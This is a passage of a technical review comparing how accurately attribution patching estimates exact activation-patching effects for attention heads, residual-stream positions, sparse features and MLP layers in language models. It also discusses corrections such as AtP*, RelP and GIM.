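The choice of replacement can more than double the median head error, as in Gemma-2-2B, and no type consistently gives the lowest error. In all but one run, head errors stay below 20%, less than half the residual-stream errors of 42% to 45%. The exception is Pythia-1B with random tokens, at 42.6%. Zhang and Wang treat this run as an outlier because it had unusually large displacements and only 320 records. It may still be a sign that attribution patching can estimate heads as badly as the residual stream when the displacement is large enough. The paper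 has no comparable test for the residual stream or MLP outputs, so their errors could be lower under a milder corruption.

The output score seems to matter less. For 128 neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia-410M, patched before the activation function, the median error was 38.9% with the logit difference, 40.9% with log-probability and 33.3% with the raw logit of the correct token. The intervals for all three overlap. This is weak evidence about the rest of the model, because a patch in the last MLP layer passes through very little of the network before it reaches the output.

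### Does model size explain the weak Qwen2-7B results?

Qwen2-7B is the largest model that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested, and its residual-stream and attention correlations are the lowest in their table. They argue that attribution patching becomes less reliable in deep, highly nonlinear networks, and their figures offer some support for this. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2 each appear in more than one size, and in each family the largest model has a lower correlation than the smallest for every component type, but some of the differences are tiny, such as 0.507 against 0.501 for Pythia's MLP outputs.

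Size explains the differences between model families less well. Gemma2-2B has roughly three times as many parameters as GPT-2 Large, but its correlations are higher for both attention (0.942 against 0.461) and MLP outputs (0.910 against 0.006). Depth doesn't explain the Qwen2-7B figures either. Attribution patching works poorly for attention and MLP outputs in Qwen2-7B, which has 28 layers, but well in Gemma2-2B, which has 26.

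Zhang and Wang tested attention heads in models of up to nine billion parameters. The table shows their top-5 relative error, the measure on which the 68.7% above is based. In the Greater-Than task, the model has to complete a span of years with an end year later than the start year.

| Model | IOI | Factual completion | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.1% | not reported | 44.1% |
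| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 41.6% | not reported |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 51.7% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 53.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | not reported | 60.8% | not reported |

Error shows no clear trend with model size. On IOI, the error in Llama-3.1-8B is less than two percentage points above the error in GPT-2 Small. On the other two tasks, the smallest model tested has the highest error. The best evidence for a size effect is the rise in error from 51.7% to 60.8% between the two Gemma models on factual completion, but this is a single pair. Error varies more with the task than with model size. Rank agreement on IOI does not decline steadily with size either, with Kendall correlations of 0.57 in GPT-2 Small, 0.35 in Pythia-410M, 0.65 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B.

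Neuron estimates can also be accurate in much larger models. Zhang and colleagues measured summed relative errors of 1.4% to 1.8% for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B. They then tested three tasks in each of three models, the largest being Qwen3-32B, and attribution patching alone kept the error within 2% in seven of the nine combinations. In the other two, replacing 16 estimates per layer with exact measurements brought the error within 2%, out of 17,408 neurons per layer in one model and 25,600 in the other. But these experiments cover only three layers per model, none of them near the input, and they don't test whole MLP outputs or the residual stream, so they would not reveal an effect of model size limited to large components or early layers.

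Something specific to Qwen2-7B may also have gone wrong. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' correction raises the attention and MLP correlations in GPT-2 Large above 0.95, so unreliable gradients probably caused most of the error there. In Qwen2-7B the corrected correlations are still only 0.549 to 0.622, whereas in every other model they are at least 0.769. Either the correction doesn't suit this model, or the problem affects both methods. If the experiment used 16-bit arithmetic, rounding errors could have obscured small differences between runs, including those that define the exact effects. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't report the precision they used, whereas Zhang and colleagues ran their models in 32-bit. The exact effects in Qwen2-7B may also have been too small on these prompts to give a stable correlation.

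Model size alone therefore explains the difference poorly, though it may contribute. Models can differ sharply under the same protocol for reasons other than size, as the two robot-control models in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* do. Rerunning Qwen2-7B in 32-bit precision and reporting the sizes of the exact effects and confidence intervals over prompts would test both numerical explanations. Running the same experiment on Qwen2-1.5B would add a point between the two sizes already tested. The nearest existing data come from Zhang and colleagues, who measured all 784 attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a successor of about the same size. But their tables report only how much corrections changed the head errors, so they don't show whether the uncorrected estimates were as poor as those in Qwen2-7B.

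## Residual-stream positions and layer normalisation

Zhang and Wang found that residual-stream positions had the highest median error of any component they measured, at 42% in GPT-2 Small and 45% in Pythia-410M. Nanda attributed much of this problem to layer normalisation. But when other researchers removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 Small, the estimates did not improve, so his explanation is incomplete at best.

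### What a residual-stream patch changes

A residual-stream patch replaces the whole running sum at a position, so the difference between the old and new activations can be as long as the old activation. If the two activations have the same length, the difference equals that length when they point 60 degrees apart and is about 1.41 times that length at 90 degrees.

Some residual-stream patches are smaller than this. In the John and Mary prompts, the embeddings differ only at the second mention of the subject. Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the two residual streams are identical at every position before the second mention. At those positions δ is zero, and so are the estimate and the exact effect. At positions after the second mention, δ contains only what attention heads have carried over from earlier positions.

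A patch to the residual stream can affect every later layer. In GPT-2 Small, a patch at the start of layer 5 changes the input to 84 heads and seven MLP layers. It can also change both the attention weights and the values within one head, which the head multiplies together. Suppose a patch raises a head's attention weight on a token from 0.2 to 0.6 and the token's value from 1 to 3. The head's output for that token rises from 0.2 to 1.8, an exact effect of 1.6. The gradient estimate adds the change in weight times the old value (0.4 × 1) to the change in value times the old weight (0.2 × 2), which gives 0.8. It omits the product of the two changes (0.4 × 2), which is the other 0.8. Patching only the weight or only the value would give no error here.

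Nanda calls this multi-feature dependence and expects a linear estimate to miss it. He notes that a large patch is more likely to involve it because a whole residual-stream vector carries many features.

For two of these patches, a researcher can find the estimate's error without any activation patching. If the prompts differ in one token, replacing the stream at that token before layer 0 turns the corrupted run into the clean run. The exact effect is then the difference between the two runs' output scores. The same is true of replacing the stream at the final token after the last layer, because the prediction depends only on the stream there. Both scores are available from the two forward passes that attribution patching needs.

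A full exact sweep of the residual stream also takes fairly little compute. Only five token positions in the John and Mary prompts can have a non-zero effect, so covering all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small takes 60 forward passes.

### Nanda's explanation in two dimensions

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Only the division is nonlinear. In two dimensions, this step on its own divides a vector *x* by its length |*x*|, which moves it onto a circle of radius 1. Stretching *x* doesn't change the result, but moving *x* sideways rotates the result around the circle.

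If *x* = (3, 0) and the output score is the second coordinate of *x*/|*x*|, the score starts at 0 and its gradient is (0, 1/3). Attribution patching therefore estimates the change in score as a third of the change in *x*'s second coordinate.

- For δ = (0, 0.3), the estimate is 0.100. The exact effect is 0.3 / √(3² + 0.3²) = 0.0995.
- For δ = (0, 3), the estimate is 1. The exact effect is 3 / √(3² + 3²) = 0.707.

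The estimate is 0.5% too high for the short displacement and 41% too high for the long one. The gradient at the starting point treats the vector's length as constant because a tiny sideways step barely changes it, but a sideways step as long as the vector itself increases its length by 41%.

Nanda argues that attribution patching works for small patches because two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost at right angles, and most of the residual stream is irrelevant to any one task. Patching a head output therefore usually moves the stream nearly at right angles to its current direction, by a small fraction of its length, as in the first case. He expects normalisation to break the approximation for full residual-stream patches.

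A residual-stream patch removes the old vector as well as adding a new one, and layer normalisation makes the gradient zero along the old vector. Suppose the patch turns (3, 0) into (0, 3), and the score, like a logit difference, is the second coordinate minus the first after the vector is scaled to unit length. The score goes from −1 to 1, so the exact effect is 2. The estimate is only 1, because it counts the new feature but not the loss of the old one.

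Nanda suggests a possible repair, which is to treat the normalisation scale as a constant when computing the gradient. He considers this justified if the model doesn't use normalisation for meaningful computation, and a bad idea if it does. In two dimensions the repair works for one kind of patch and does nothing for the other:

| Displacement from (3, 0) | Estimate | Estimate with frozen scale | Exact effect |
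|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.3) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.0995 |
| (0, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0.707 |
| (−3, 3) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Freezing the scale gives the right answer in the last row because the old and new vectors have the same length, so the patch doesn't change the true scale. This case is probably closer to a real residual-stream patch, which swaps one naturally occurring vector for another from the same layer and position.

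The reliability score is 1.5 for (−3, 3), which is a clear warning. But it is zero for (0, 3), where the whole error is in the remainder, as it was at the sigmoid's midpoint.

### How much error normalisation can cause at the last layer

After the last layer, the final normalisation is the only nonlinear step before the logits. Nanda expected residual-stream estimates near this point to be almost perfect, and was surprised that they were not. He blamed layer normalisation.

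The two-dimensional calculation extends to any number of dimensions. Let *x* be the final vector in the run that receives the patch, *y* its replacement, *c* the cosine of the angle between them, and *r* the length of *y* divided by the length of *x*. If *M* is the logit difference without its constant offset, then

- exact effect = *M*(*y*) − *M*(*x*)
- estimate = *r* [*M*(*y*) − *c* *M*(*x*)]
- estimate with frozen scale = *r* *M*(*y*) − *M*(*x*).

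In a symmetric IOI pair, the two prompts favour opposite names by about the same margin, so *M*(*x*) is roughly −*M*(*y*). If the vectors also have equal length, the estimate is (1 + *c*)/2 times the exact effect.

| Cosine between the two vectors | Displacement relative to vector length | Estimate as share of exact effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 75% |
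| 0 | 1.41 | 50% |

Two prompts that differ in one name probably produce final vectors with a lot in common, since both represent English text, the same sentence and the expectation of a name. If so, normalisation would make the last estimate only slightly too small. A severe failure there would require a large angle between the vectors or a large difference in their lengths, and a researcher can check both from the stored activations. One layer earlier, the patch also passes through an attention layer and an MLP layer, so an error there could come from either of these or from normalisation.

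The formula doesn't cover patches in early layers. A patch at the start of GPT-2 Small passes through 25 normalisation steps, two in each layer and one at the end, and the errors they cause could accumulate or cancel out.

### Removing layer normalisation from the model

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes a direct test of whether normalisation is the main source of error. The researchers replaced the standard deviation in each normalisation step of GPT-2 Small with a fixed number, which makes the step linear. They removed the steps one at a time and fine-tuned the model between removals, for 300 training steps in total. The final model's loss on web text was 3.08, compared with 3.10 for the original model and 3.01 for a control model fine-tuned for the same number of steps with its normalisation intact.

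They then patched the residual stream before each of the twelve layers on 480 IOI prompts, in all three models. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over token positions in the control model and subtracted the same sum for the model without normalisation, so a positive difference would mean that removing normalisation had reduced the error. The mean difference across layers was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082).

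Removal made the estimates very slightly worse on average, if it changed them at all. If the twelve layers are treated as independent, the standard error is about 0.024, so the average is about one standard error from zero. The spread is three times the average, so the estimates probably improved in some layers and got worse in others. The researchers conclude that other nonlinearities probably limit attribution patching's accuracy.

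A different measurement on the same models confirms that removing normalisation had a real effect. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a head contributes to the logits without passing through later layers, and it holds the final normalisation scale fixed to do so. Its average error was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect in the original GPT-2 Small, 58% in the control, and zero in the model without normalisation. Normalisation was therefore the only source of error for the direct path to the output, but it was apparently not an important source of error for residual-stream patches that pass through whole layers.

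The test is good evidence that residual-stream estimates can be just as bad without layer normalisation, and that removing it does not fix them. It is weaker evidence about what causes the errors in the original GPT-2 Small.

The model without normalisation differs from the original in more than the missing normalisation. Fine-tuning included an extra penalty that pushed the residual-stream vectors at different positions towards similar lengths. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 with normalisation, but stays between roughly 300 and 500 after removal. The remaining softmaxes and activation functions may also have become more strongly curved to compensate. The researchers recommend caution in using these models as stand-ins for the originals.

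Second, errors from different sources can have opposite signs. If normalisation made an estimate too low and an MLP layer made it too high, removing normalisation could leave the total error unchanged or increase it.

Third, the researchers patched the stream before each layer but not after the last one. The model without normalisation is linear from there to the logits, so the estimate for a logit difference must be exact. Nanda's explanation could still be right for that position.

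### Freezing the normalisation scale

RelP, introduced by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, changes only the backward pass. It treats the normalisation scale as a constant, as Nanda suggested, and also changes how the gradient passes through activation functions and, in some models, multiplicative gates. On the IOI task, its residual-stream correlations were higher than attribution patching's in all eight models. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation rose from 0.753 to 0.968. The smallest gain was in GPT-2 Large, from 0.740 to 0.853, and the largest was in Gemma2-2B, from 0.391 to 0.769.

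This result is compatible with the removal experiment, although the two seem to conflict. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test the changes separately, so the gain could come mostly from the activation functions. The studies also used different metrics, as one summed absolute errors and the other used Pearson correlation, which can rise even if the sizes of the estimates remain wrong. Finally, both the exact effects and the estimates in the removal experiment came from a modified model, whereas RelP's estimates were compared with exact effects in the original model.

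RelP shows that a single backward pass can locate important residual-stream positions much better than the ordinary gradient does. The low correlations are therefore not an inevitable result of using only one backward pass.

RelP's results also help explain why the ordinary gradient has a lower correlation on IOI. Nanda lists five sources of nonlinearity in a transformer: the attention softmax, the multiplication of values by attention weights, MLP activation functions, layer normalisation and the final softmax. The logit difference avoids the final softmax. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, so RelP differentiates the attention softmax and the multiplication in the ordinary way. Its correlation still reached 0.968 in GPT-2 Small, so attention probably isn't the main cause. Of the two remaining sources, the removal experiment counts against normalisation, which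 makes MLP activation functions the more likely cause, although neither study tested this directly.

The clearest way to separate the two would be to run RelP on the original GPT-2 Small twice, once with only the normalisation scale frozen and once with only the activation-function change, and report both correlation and absolute error for each run. If freezing the scale alone gave most of the improvement, Nanda's explanation would be largely right for the original model despite the removal result.

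Freezing the scale introduces error for smaller patches. The 49% error of direct logit attribution arises because the method holds the final scale fixed. Removing one head changes the scale only a little, but this change multiplies the token's entire logit, which can be much larger than the head's own contribution. An ordinary gradient accounts for the scale's response to a small patch. A frozen scale therefore works better for swaps between vectors of similar length than for removing a component, particularly when the output score is a single logit.

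*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on how much of a model's response to an intervention comes from changes in the normalisation scale. The experiment removed the main name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small, which copy the correct name to the output, and measured how much the importance of their backup heads grew. With every normalisation scale fixed at its value from the intact run, the backup heads kept 81% of this growth, so most of it did not come from rescaling. The average for the other heads went from about zero to slightly negative, so the scale also had a weak effect across many heads. Removing a head is a much smaller intervention than patching the residual stream, so normalisation could account for a larger share of the response to a residual-stream patch.

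### Sparse features of the same stream

Estimates were far more accurate for the sparse-autoencoder features that Zhang and Wang patched one at a time in GPT-2 Small. They used 50 IOI prompts and patched at the start of each layer. Each autoencoder has 24,576 features, only some of which are active on a given prompt.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Features patched | 2,476 | 2,500 |
| Correlation with exact effects | 0.9999 | 0.9996 |
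| Mean absolute error | 0.000048 | 0.000669 |

The mean error is about 14 times as large in layer 9 as in layer 5. Zhang and Wang explain that more features have large effects in later layers, so a larger absolute error there doesn't necessarily mean a larger relative error. They don't report relative errors for features. They included every feature whose exact effect was above 0.00000001, so many of the features in these averages may be irrelevant to the task. A few features with large effects could account for most of the 0.9996 correlation, though it would be hard to get a correlation that high if the estimates for those features were badly wrong.

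Adding up the estimates for individual features, even if each one is accurate, gives the same poor estimate as patching the whole vector, because the estimate is linear in the displacement. In the two-dimensional example, the displacement (0, 3) consists of ten steps of (0, 0.3). Each step alone has an estimate of 0.100 and an exact effect of 0.0995, an error of 0.5%. The ten estimates sum to 1 and the ten separate exact effects sum to 0.995, but the exact effect of all ten steps together is 0.707, so nearly all of the error comes from interactions between the steps.

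The same thing probably happens in GPT-2 Small. If the estimate is almost exact for each feature but poor for the full vector, most of the error must come from interactions between features or from parts of the vector that the features don't include. A second-order correction gives some support for interactions. On Zhang and Wang's factual prompts, adding the second-order term for the whole vector, which includes interactions between pairs of features, reduced the median residual-stream error in GPT-2 Small from 42.1% to 14.2%. The feature experiment used a different task, so comparing the two results doesn't directly measure the size of the interactions.

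Attribution patching seems very accurate for estimating what one feature does while the rest of the stream stays the same, at least in these two layers. It is much less accurate for estimating what happens when all the information at a position changes.

Feature estimates also leave out the reconstruction error, the part of the residual-stream vector that the autoencoder fails to represent. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built circuits from sparse features in Pythia-70M, removing the residual stream's reconstruction errors severely reduced the circuits' performance, while removing those of the attention and MLP layers had a smaller effect. Zhang and Wang measured accuracy only for the features, so their figures don't show whether a gradient estimate is accurate for the reconstruction error. Patching the error exactly takes one forward pass per position and layer, because it is a single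 vector at each.

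## Attention heads: outputs, queries and keys

Attribution patching usually gives good estimates for an attention head's output, but it can give very bad ones for the head's queries and keys. Unlike an output patch, a query or key patch passes through that head's softmax.

### Head outputs and values

A head's output passes through only a fixed matrix before reaching the residual stream, so that step is linear. Patching the output usually changes the stream by a small amount relative to its size, so the next layer normalisation is also close to linear. The median head errors of 4% to 7% on factual prompts are consistent with this explanation.

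The head may attend to completely different tokens on the two prompts, but this causes no error in the estimate for its output. The researcher stores the output from both runs, so the difference between them already includes the full effect of the change in attention. The gradient is used only to estimate how the rest of the model responds.

The effect of patching a value is also easy to estimate, because the attention weights don't change. If a position gives a token a weight of 0.3, the head's output there changes by exactly 0.3 times the change in that token's value. Zhang and Wang point out that attention as a whole isn't linear once queries or keys also vary. Value patches can still produce some error, because a patch can change the head's output at every later position, and the curvature of later layers may affect how they respond to many small changes at once.

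### What softmax does to queries and keys

A query or key affects the output only through the attention weights. Patching either one changes the attention scores linearly, but the softmax that follows can make the gradient approximation very inaccurate.

Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, with the first token's score at *x* and the second's fixed at 0. The first token's weight is *w* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), and its slope is *w*(1 − *w*). At *x* = 6, the weight is 0.9975 and the slope is 0.0025. If a patched key moves the score to −2, the weight drops to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The linear estimate from the gradient is 0.0025 × (−8), or about −0.020, about 45 times too small.

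| Score moves | Exact change in weight | Gradient's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| From 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 |
| From −2 to 6 | +0.878 | +0.840 |
| From 1 to −1 | −0.462 | −0.393 |
| From 6 to 4 | −0.016 | −0.005 |

Saturation matters only if the patch moves the score out of the flat part of the curve. In the last row the score stays in the flat part, so the prediction is too small by a factor of three, but the error is negligible because the effect itself is tiny. The first two rows use the same pair of scores in opposite directions, and only the prediction that starts at 6 is badly wrong. The prediction from −2 is good partly by luck, because the slope rises and then falls between the two scores and its average happens to be close to its value at −2.

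### The query-key fix

Kramár and colleagues correct for saturation by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its queries.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, store its keys and attention weights, and run a backward pass to get the gradient of the output score with respect to each weight.
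3. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives the weights that the head would have after the patch.
4. Subtract the clean weights, multiply each difference by the gradient for that weight, and add up the results.

In the two-token example, step 3 gives the exact change of −0.878. Because the head's output is linear in its attention weights, the corrected estimate equals the estimate for replacing the head's output with the one the patched query would produce. The fix therefore makes the effect of patching a query about as easy to estimate as the effect of patching a head output, but it doesn't remove errors that arise later in the model.

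Keys take more work because each key affects the softmax at its own position and at every later one. If every softmax were recomputed for every key, compute would grow with the cube of the prompt length. But a key patch changes only one score in each softmax, so the other weights keep their proportions to one another. The patched key's new weight can therefore be calculated by converting its old weight to log-odds, adding the change in score, and converting back. If a weight starts at 0.8 and its score falls by 2, the new weight is 0.35, and all the other weights grow by the same factor of about 3.2. With this shortcut, compute grows with the square of the prompt length, as it does for ordinary attention.

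Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute in total than two forward passes. Attribution patching takes roughly four, so the corrected version takes less than about six, however many heads the model has. The full method, AtP*, also uses a separate correction, GradDrop, for cancellation.

### How well the fix works

Kramár and colleagues tested attention components and neurons separately because they expected the two to have effects of different sizes. They used four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

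| | Attention components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| What they patched | Each head's query, key, value and output at each position | Each MLP neuron, after its activation function, at each position |
| Single prompt pairs | One IOI pair and one pair of random text passages | One pair asking for a city's country and the same random pair |
| Larger prompt sets | 120 IOI pairs | 100 pairs that call for "a" or "an" |

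They counted the forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest exact effects, and compared this with the count for a perfect ordering. The alternatives included patching components in random order, patching random subsets, and patching fixed blocks of components and then searching the important blocks. Attribution patching needed fewer forward passes than these alternatives in both groups, and was only somewhat less effective on the random passages than on the carefully matched pairs.

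The clearest evidence of saturation is a plot of attention components in Pythia-12B on the city pair. Attribution patching ranked many components with large effects far too low, and most of these were queries and keys. Patching many of them also changed an attention weight substantially, as the softmax explanation predicts. The query-key fix removed most of these false negatives. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for attention components generally, and plain attribution patching for neurons when there are many prompt pairs.

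They ranked components but didn't compare the sizes of the estimates with those of the exact effects, so their results can't show how large the remaining errors are. Their cost curves also pool queries, keys, values and outputs, with no separate score for queries and keys.

On the 120 IOI pairs in Pythia-12B, AtP*'s rankings matched the exact effects notably less well when those effects came from denoising (patching clean activations into a corrupted run) instead of noising. Kramár and colleagues say they have no satisfactory explanation. Saturation inside the patched head isn't an obvious cause, because AtP* already includes the query-key fix. Anyone who uses denoising should therefore be more cautious about relying on these results.

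Nanda got good estimates for queries and keys on IOI in GPT-2 Small without the fix, perhaps because those prompts moved few attention scores out of a flat region of the softmax. But the studies also differ in model, task and the run that supplies the gradient, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. The fix takes little compute, so researchers can apply it whenever queries and keys matter without settling this question.

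### When several tokens carry the same information

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe another way softmax can make gradients small, which they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens whose values are both 1, and gives almost none to a third token whose value is 0. The head's output is about 1. Suppressing the score of either attended token leaves the output almost unchanged, because the softmax moves the weight to the other. Suppressing both scores moves the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

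Let *s* be the attention weight on one token and *g* the rate at which the output score rises with that weight. Let *ḡ* be the average of these rates over all tokens, weighted by attention. A rearranged version of their formula is

gradient with respect to the token's attention score = *s*(*g* − *ḡ*).

The result is close to zero if the head gives the token almost none or almost all of its attention, where the softmax is flat. It is also close to zero if all the attended tokens have about the same *g*, even when each has a moderate weight.

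The small estimate is accurate if the patch changes only one of the two scores, because the exact effect is small as well. But a patch to an earlier component may lower both scores together. Suppose the third token starts with a weight of 0.01 and both other scores fall by 8. The head's output drops from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gradient-based estimate is a drop of only 0.08. This is the same saturation as in the two-token example, since the other two tokens act as one.

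To see how common self-repair is, Edin and colleagues looked at the 1% of attention weights that mattered most for the output. They counted a case when at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of *g*. They found cases in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In cases from Llama-3.2-1B, suppressing the two largest scores together had a consistently larger effect than the sum of the effects of suppressing each alone. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists in real models. It is weaker evidence of how much error the mechanism causes, because they selected the cases for having similar values of *g* and because a single input contains a very large number of attention weights.

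### What GIM changes

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three ways.

GIM halves the attention scores (a softmax temperature of 2) before computing the softmax gradient, which makes the softmax less saturated. In the two-token example, the predicted change for the move from 6 to −2 would go from −0.020 to −0.36, or to −0.18 if the gradient is also halved. Both are closer to the actual change of −0.878 but still far too small in magnitude.

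**Normalisation scale.** GIM treats the scale in layer normalisation as a constant, as Nanda suggested for residual-stream patches.

GIM halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations. Edin and colleagues give an example in which an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the gradient predicts 360 because it counts the whole product once through the query and once through the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct 180. However, if a patch sets only the query to zero, the ordinary gradient already predicts 180, and halving it gives 90. Edin and colleagues accept that the correction is too coarse when a component contributes more to one factor than to the other.

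The softmax change seems to matter least. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn and measured how well the gradients identified important input tokens. On yes/no questions in Gemma-2-2B, the score was 0.59 for full GIM, 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the frozen scale and 0.09 without the halving. The pattern was similar in most other models and datasets, although this test didn't cover attention heads.

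### GIM's conflicting results

GIM does well at finding circuits, the sets of connections that carry out a task. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, its circuits scored an average of 2.13 for preserving the model's performance, compared with 0.93 for attribution patching applied to connections. Exact activation patching of each connection was scored in only three of the benchmark's settings, and GIM beat it in two of them (2.02 against 1.21 and 2.47 against 0.85). GIM's advantage therefore can't come only from approximating activation patching more closely. It probably comes from accounting for interactions, which matter when an experiment ablates many connections at once.

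Zhang and Wang found mixed results when they tested GIM on the effects of individual heads. On 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the median head error from 4.4% to 2.6%. But on the five most important heads, GIM had a larger error than attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. The table gives some of these errors as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | GIM |
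|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-2 Small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 41.4% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 75.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 30.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 89.5% |

Both results could be correct, because GIM may improve the many small estimates that determine the median while distorting the few large ones. The halving could have this effect, since a head output that reaches later heads only through their values needs no correction at those multiplications. But Zhang and Wang mention only the softmax change when they describe their GIM baseline, so it isn't clear whether they included the halving.

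Their ranking results add to the doubt. GIM found fewer of the five most important heads than attribution patching did on IOI in Pythia-410M (72.4% against 81.6%) and on factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B (29.1% against 47.3%). Yet a separate table reports identical rank correlations and top-5, top-10 and top-20 scores for the two methods on both tasks. Averaging over prompts before ranking might hide some differences, but it's surprising that every reported digit matches. The error on the most important heads matters more for choosing which heads to study, and it gives no reason to prefer GIM for estimating single-head effects.

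Zhang and Wang's test of AtP* also needs caution. They report that their reimplementation reduced the median head error from 4.4% to 2.9%. The query-key fix can't explain this, because it changes only the estimates for queries and keys, not those for head outputs. The improvement must come from GradDrop or from a difference in the implementation. Zhang and Wang also describe the fix as making the softmax linear in the backward pass, whereas Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly.

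### A head output that attribution patching misses

Head outputs are generally easy to estimate. An exception is head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, whose estimate on IOI was less than a quarter of its exact effect. Attribution patching found nearly all the other important heads. Zhang and Wang report that the 26 heads with the largest estimates included 96%, or 25, of the 26 heads with the largest exact effects. The missing one must be head 11 in layer 4, which ranks 7th by exact effect and 27th by estimate. By the same reasoning, it is the only head missing from the top 15 and the top 20. The overlap in the top 10 is 80%, so one other head is missing there.

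Zhang and Wang call this a duplicate-token head, one that attends from a repeated token to its earlier copy. That label is probably wrong, because Wang and colleagues, who first mapped the IOI circuit in 2022, appear to list the head as a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one just before it. Zhang and Wang describe its attention pattern as diagonal, which fits a previous-token head, but a head that matches identical tokens can also produce a diagonal by attending from each token to itself. They also call head 7 in layer 10 a name mover and head 9 in layer 9 a negative name mover, which appears to be the reverse of Wang and colleagues' labels.

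The head's role suggests where the error comes from. In the usual account of the IOI circuit, later heads use previous-token information in their keys to find where a name appeared before. If so, much of this head's effect passes through the softmaxes of later heads, where saturation can make the gradient too small to reflect it. The query-key fix wouldn't help, because it recomputes the softmax only for the head whose query or key the researcher patches.

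Zhang and Wang instead say that attribution patching tends to underestimate the effects of heads with large activations, because swapping the names changes those activations more. The two explanations are compatible, since a larger change is more likely to push later attention scores out of a flat region of the softmax. The softmax explanation could be tested by holding every later head's attention weights at their unpatched values and recomputing both the exact effect and the estimate. If the effect and the estimate then agreed closely, the later softmaxes would be the main source of the error.

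## MLP layers and neurons

Attribution patching can be accurate for a single MLP neuron but inaccurate for a whole MLP layer. Its accuracy for neurons depends mainly on whether the researcher takes the gradient before or after the activation function. The best-known failure for whole layers is in the first MLP layer.

### Why the first layer fails in GPT-2

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits. A token's vector usually has a large dot product with itself, so an embedding left unchanged in the residual stream would push the model towards repeating the current word. Nanda thinks the first MLP layer in GPT-2 Small breaks this symmetry between embedding and unembedding. It writes another vector for each token, and later layers read that vector instead of the embedding.

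If so, patching this layer's output at the changed name is almost like changing the name itself, so the displacement is the full difference between two words. The gradient measures the effect of moving slightly from "Mary" towards "John", but the model only ever receives one word or the other, so training doesn't push it to respond evenly to the points in between.

Suppose an attention head attends to earlier copies of the current word. Its attention score is 6 for a matching name and 0 for the other name, and it gives no weight to other tokens. When the current word is "Mary", the earlier "John" gets a weight of 0.0025. Changing the current word to "John" swaps the two scores and raises that weight to 0.9975. The gradient at "Mary" predicts a rise of only 0.03, because after a small step towards "John", "Mary" is still by far the better match.

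### The same failure in other models

As in GPT-2 Small, the estimates for the first MLP layer are unreliable in GPT-2 Large and Pythia-410M, according to Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. An appendix to *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in Pythia-70M. The researchers patched sparse-autoencoder features and reconstruction errors on 30 sentences in which a verb has to agree with a subject on the other side of a relative clause. The estimates were generally good, though sometimes too small, with the first MLP layer and the early residual stream as notable exceptions. The appendix shows these results in scatter plots and doesn't give the size of the error in each layer.

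These two exceptions may have the same cause. Marks and colleagues number each residual-stream vector by the layer that produces it, so their layer 0 vector already includes the first MLP layer's output.

The Pythia results also show that a shared matrix can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. However, its first MLP layer fits the description of an extended embedding even better than GPT-2's does. In each Pythia layer, the attention and MLP sublayers take the same input in parallel, so the first MLP layer receives nothing from attention. Pythia also handles word order inside its attention heads instead of adding position vectors to the residual stream. The first MLP layer's input therefore depends only on the current token, so the layer outputs one fixed vector for each vocabulary entry.

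The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M fit this description. On average, five features were active for the first MLP layer's output and three for the token embedding, compared with 69 to 160 for the other five MLP layers. Changing a token probably replaces most of those five features, and each makes up a large part of the layer's output. This may be why splitting the output into features didn't prevent poor estimates here, although feature estimates were nearly exact in layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 Small.

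### How much of the low MLP correlations one layer explains

The first layer alone could explain most of the low MLP correlation in GPT-2 Small (0.195), since Nanda found good estimates for the other eleven layers. It might also explain the low correlation in GPT-2 Large (0.006). Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't report the correlation without the first layer, which would test this explanation.

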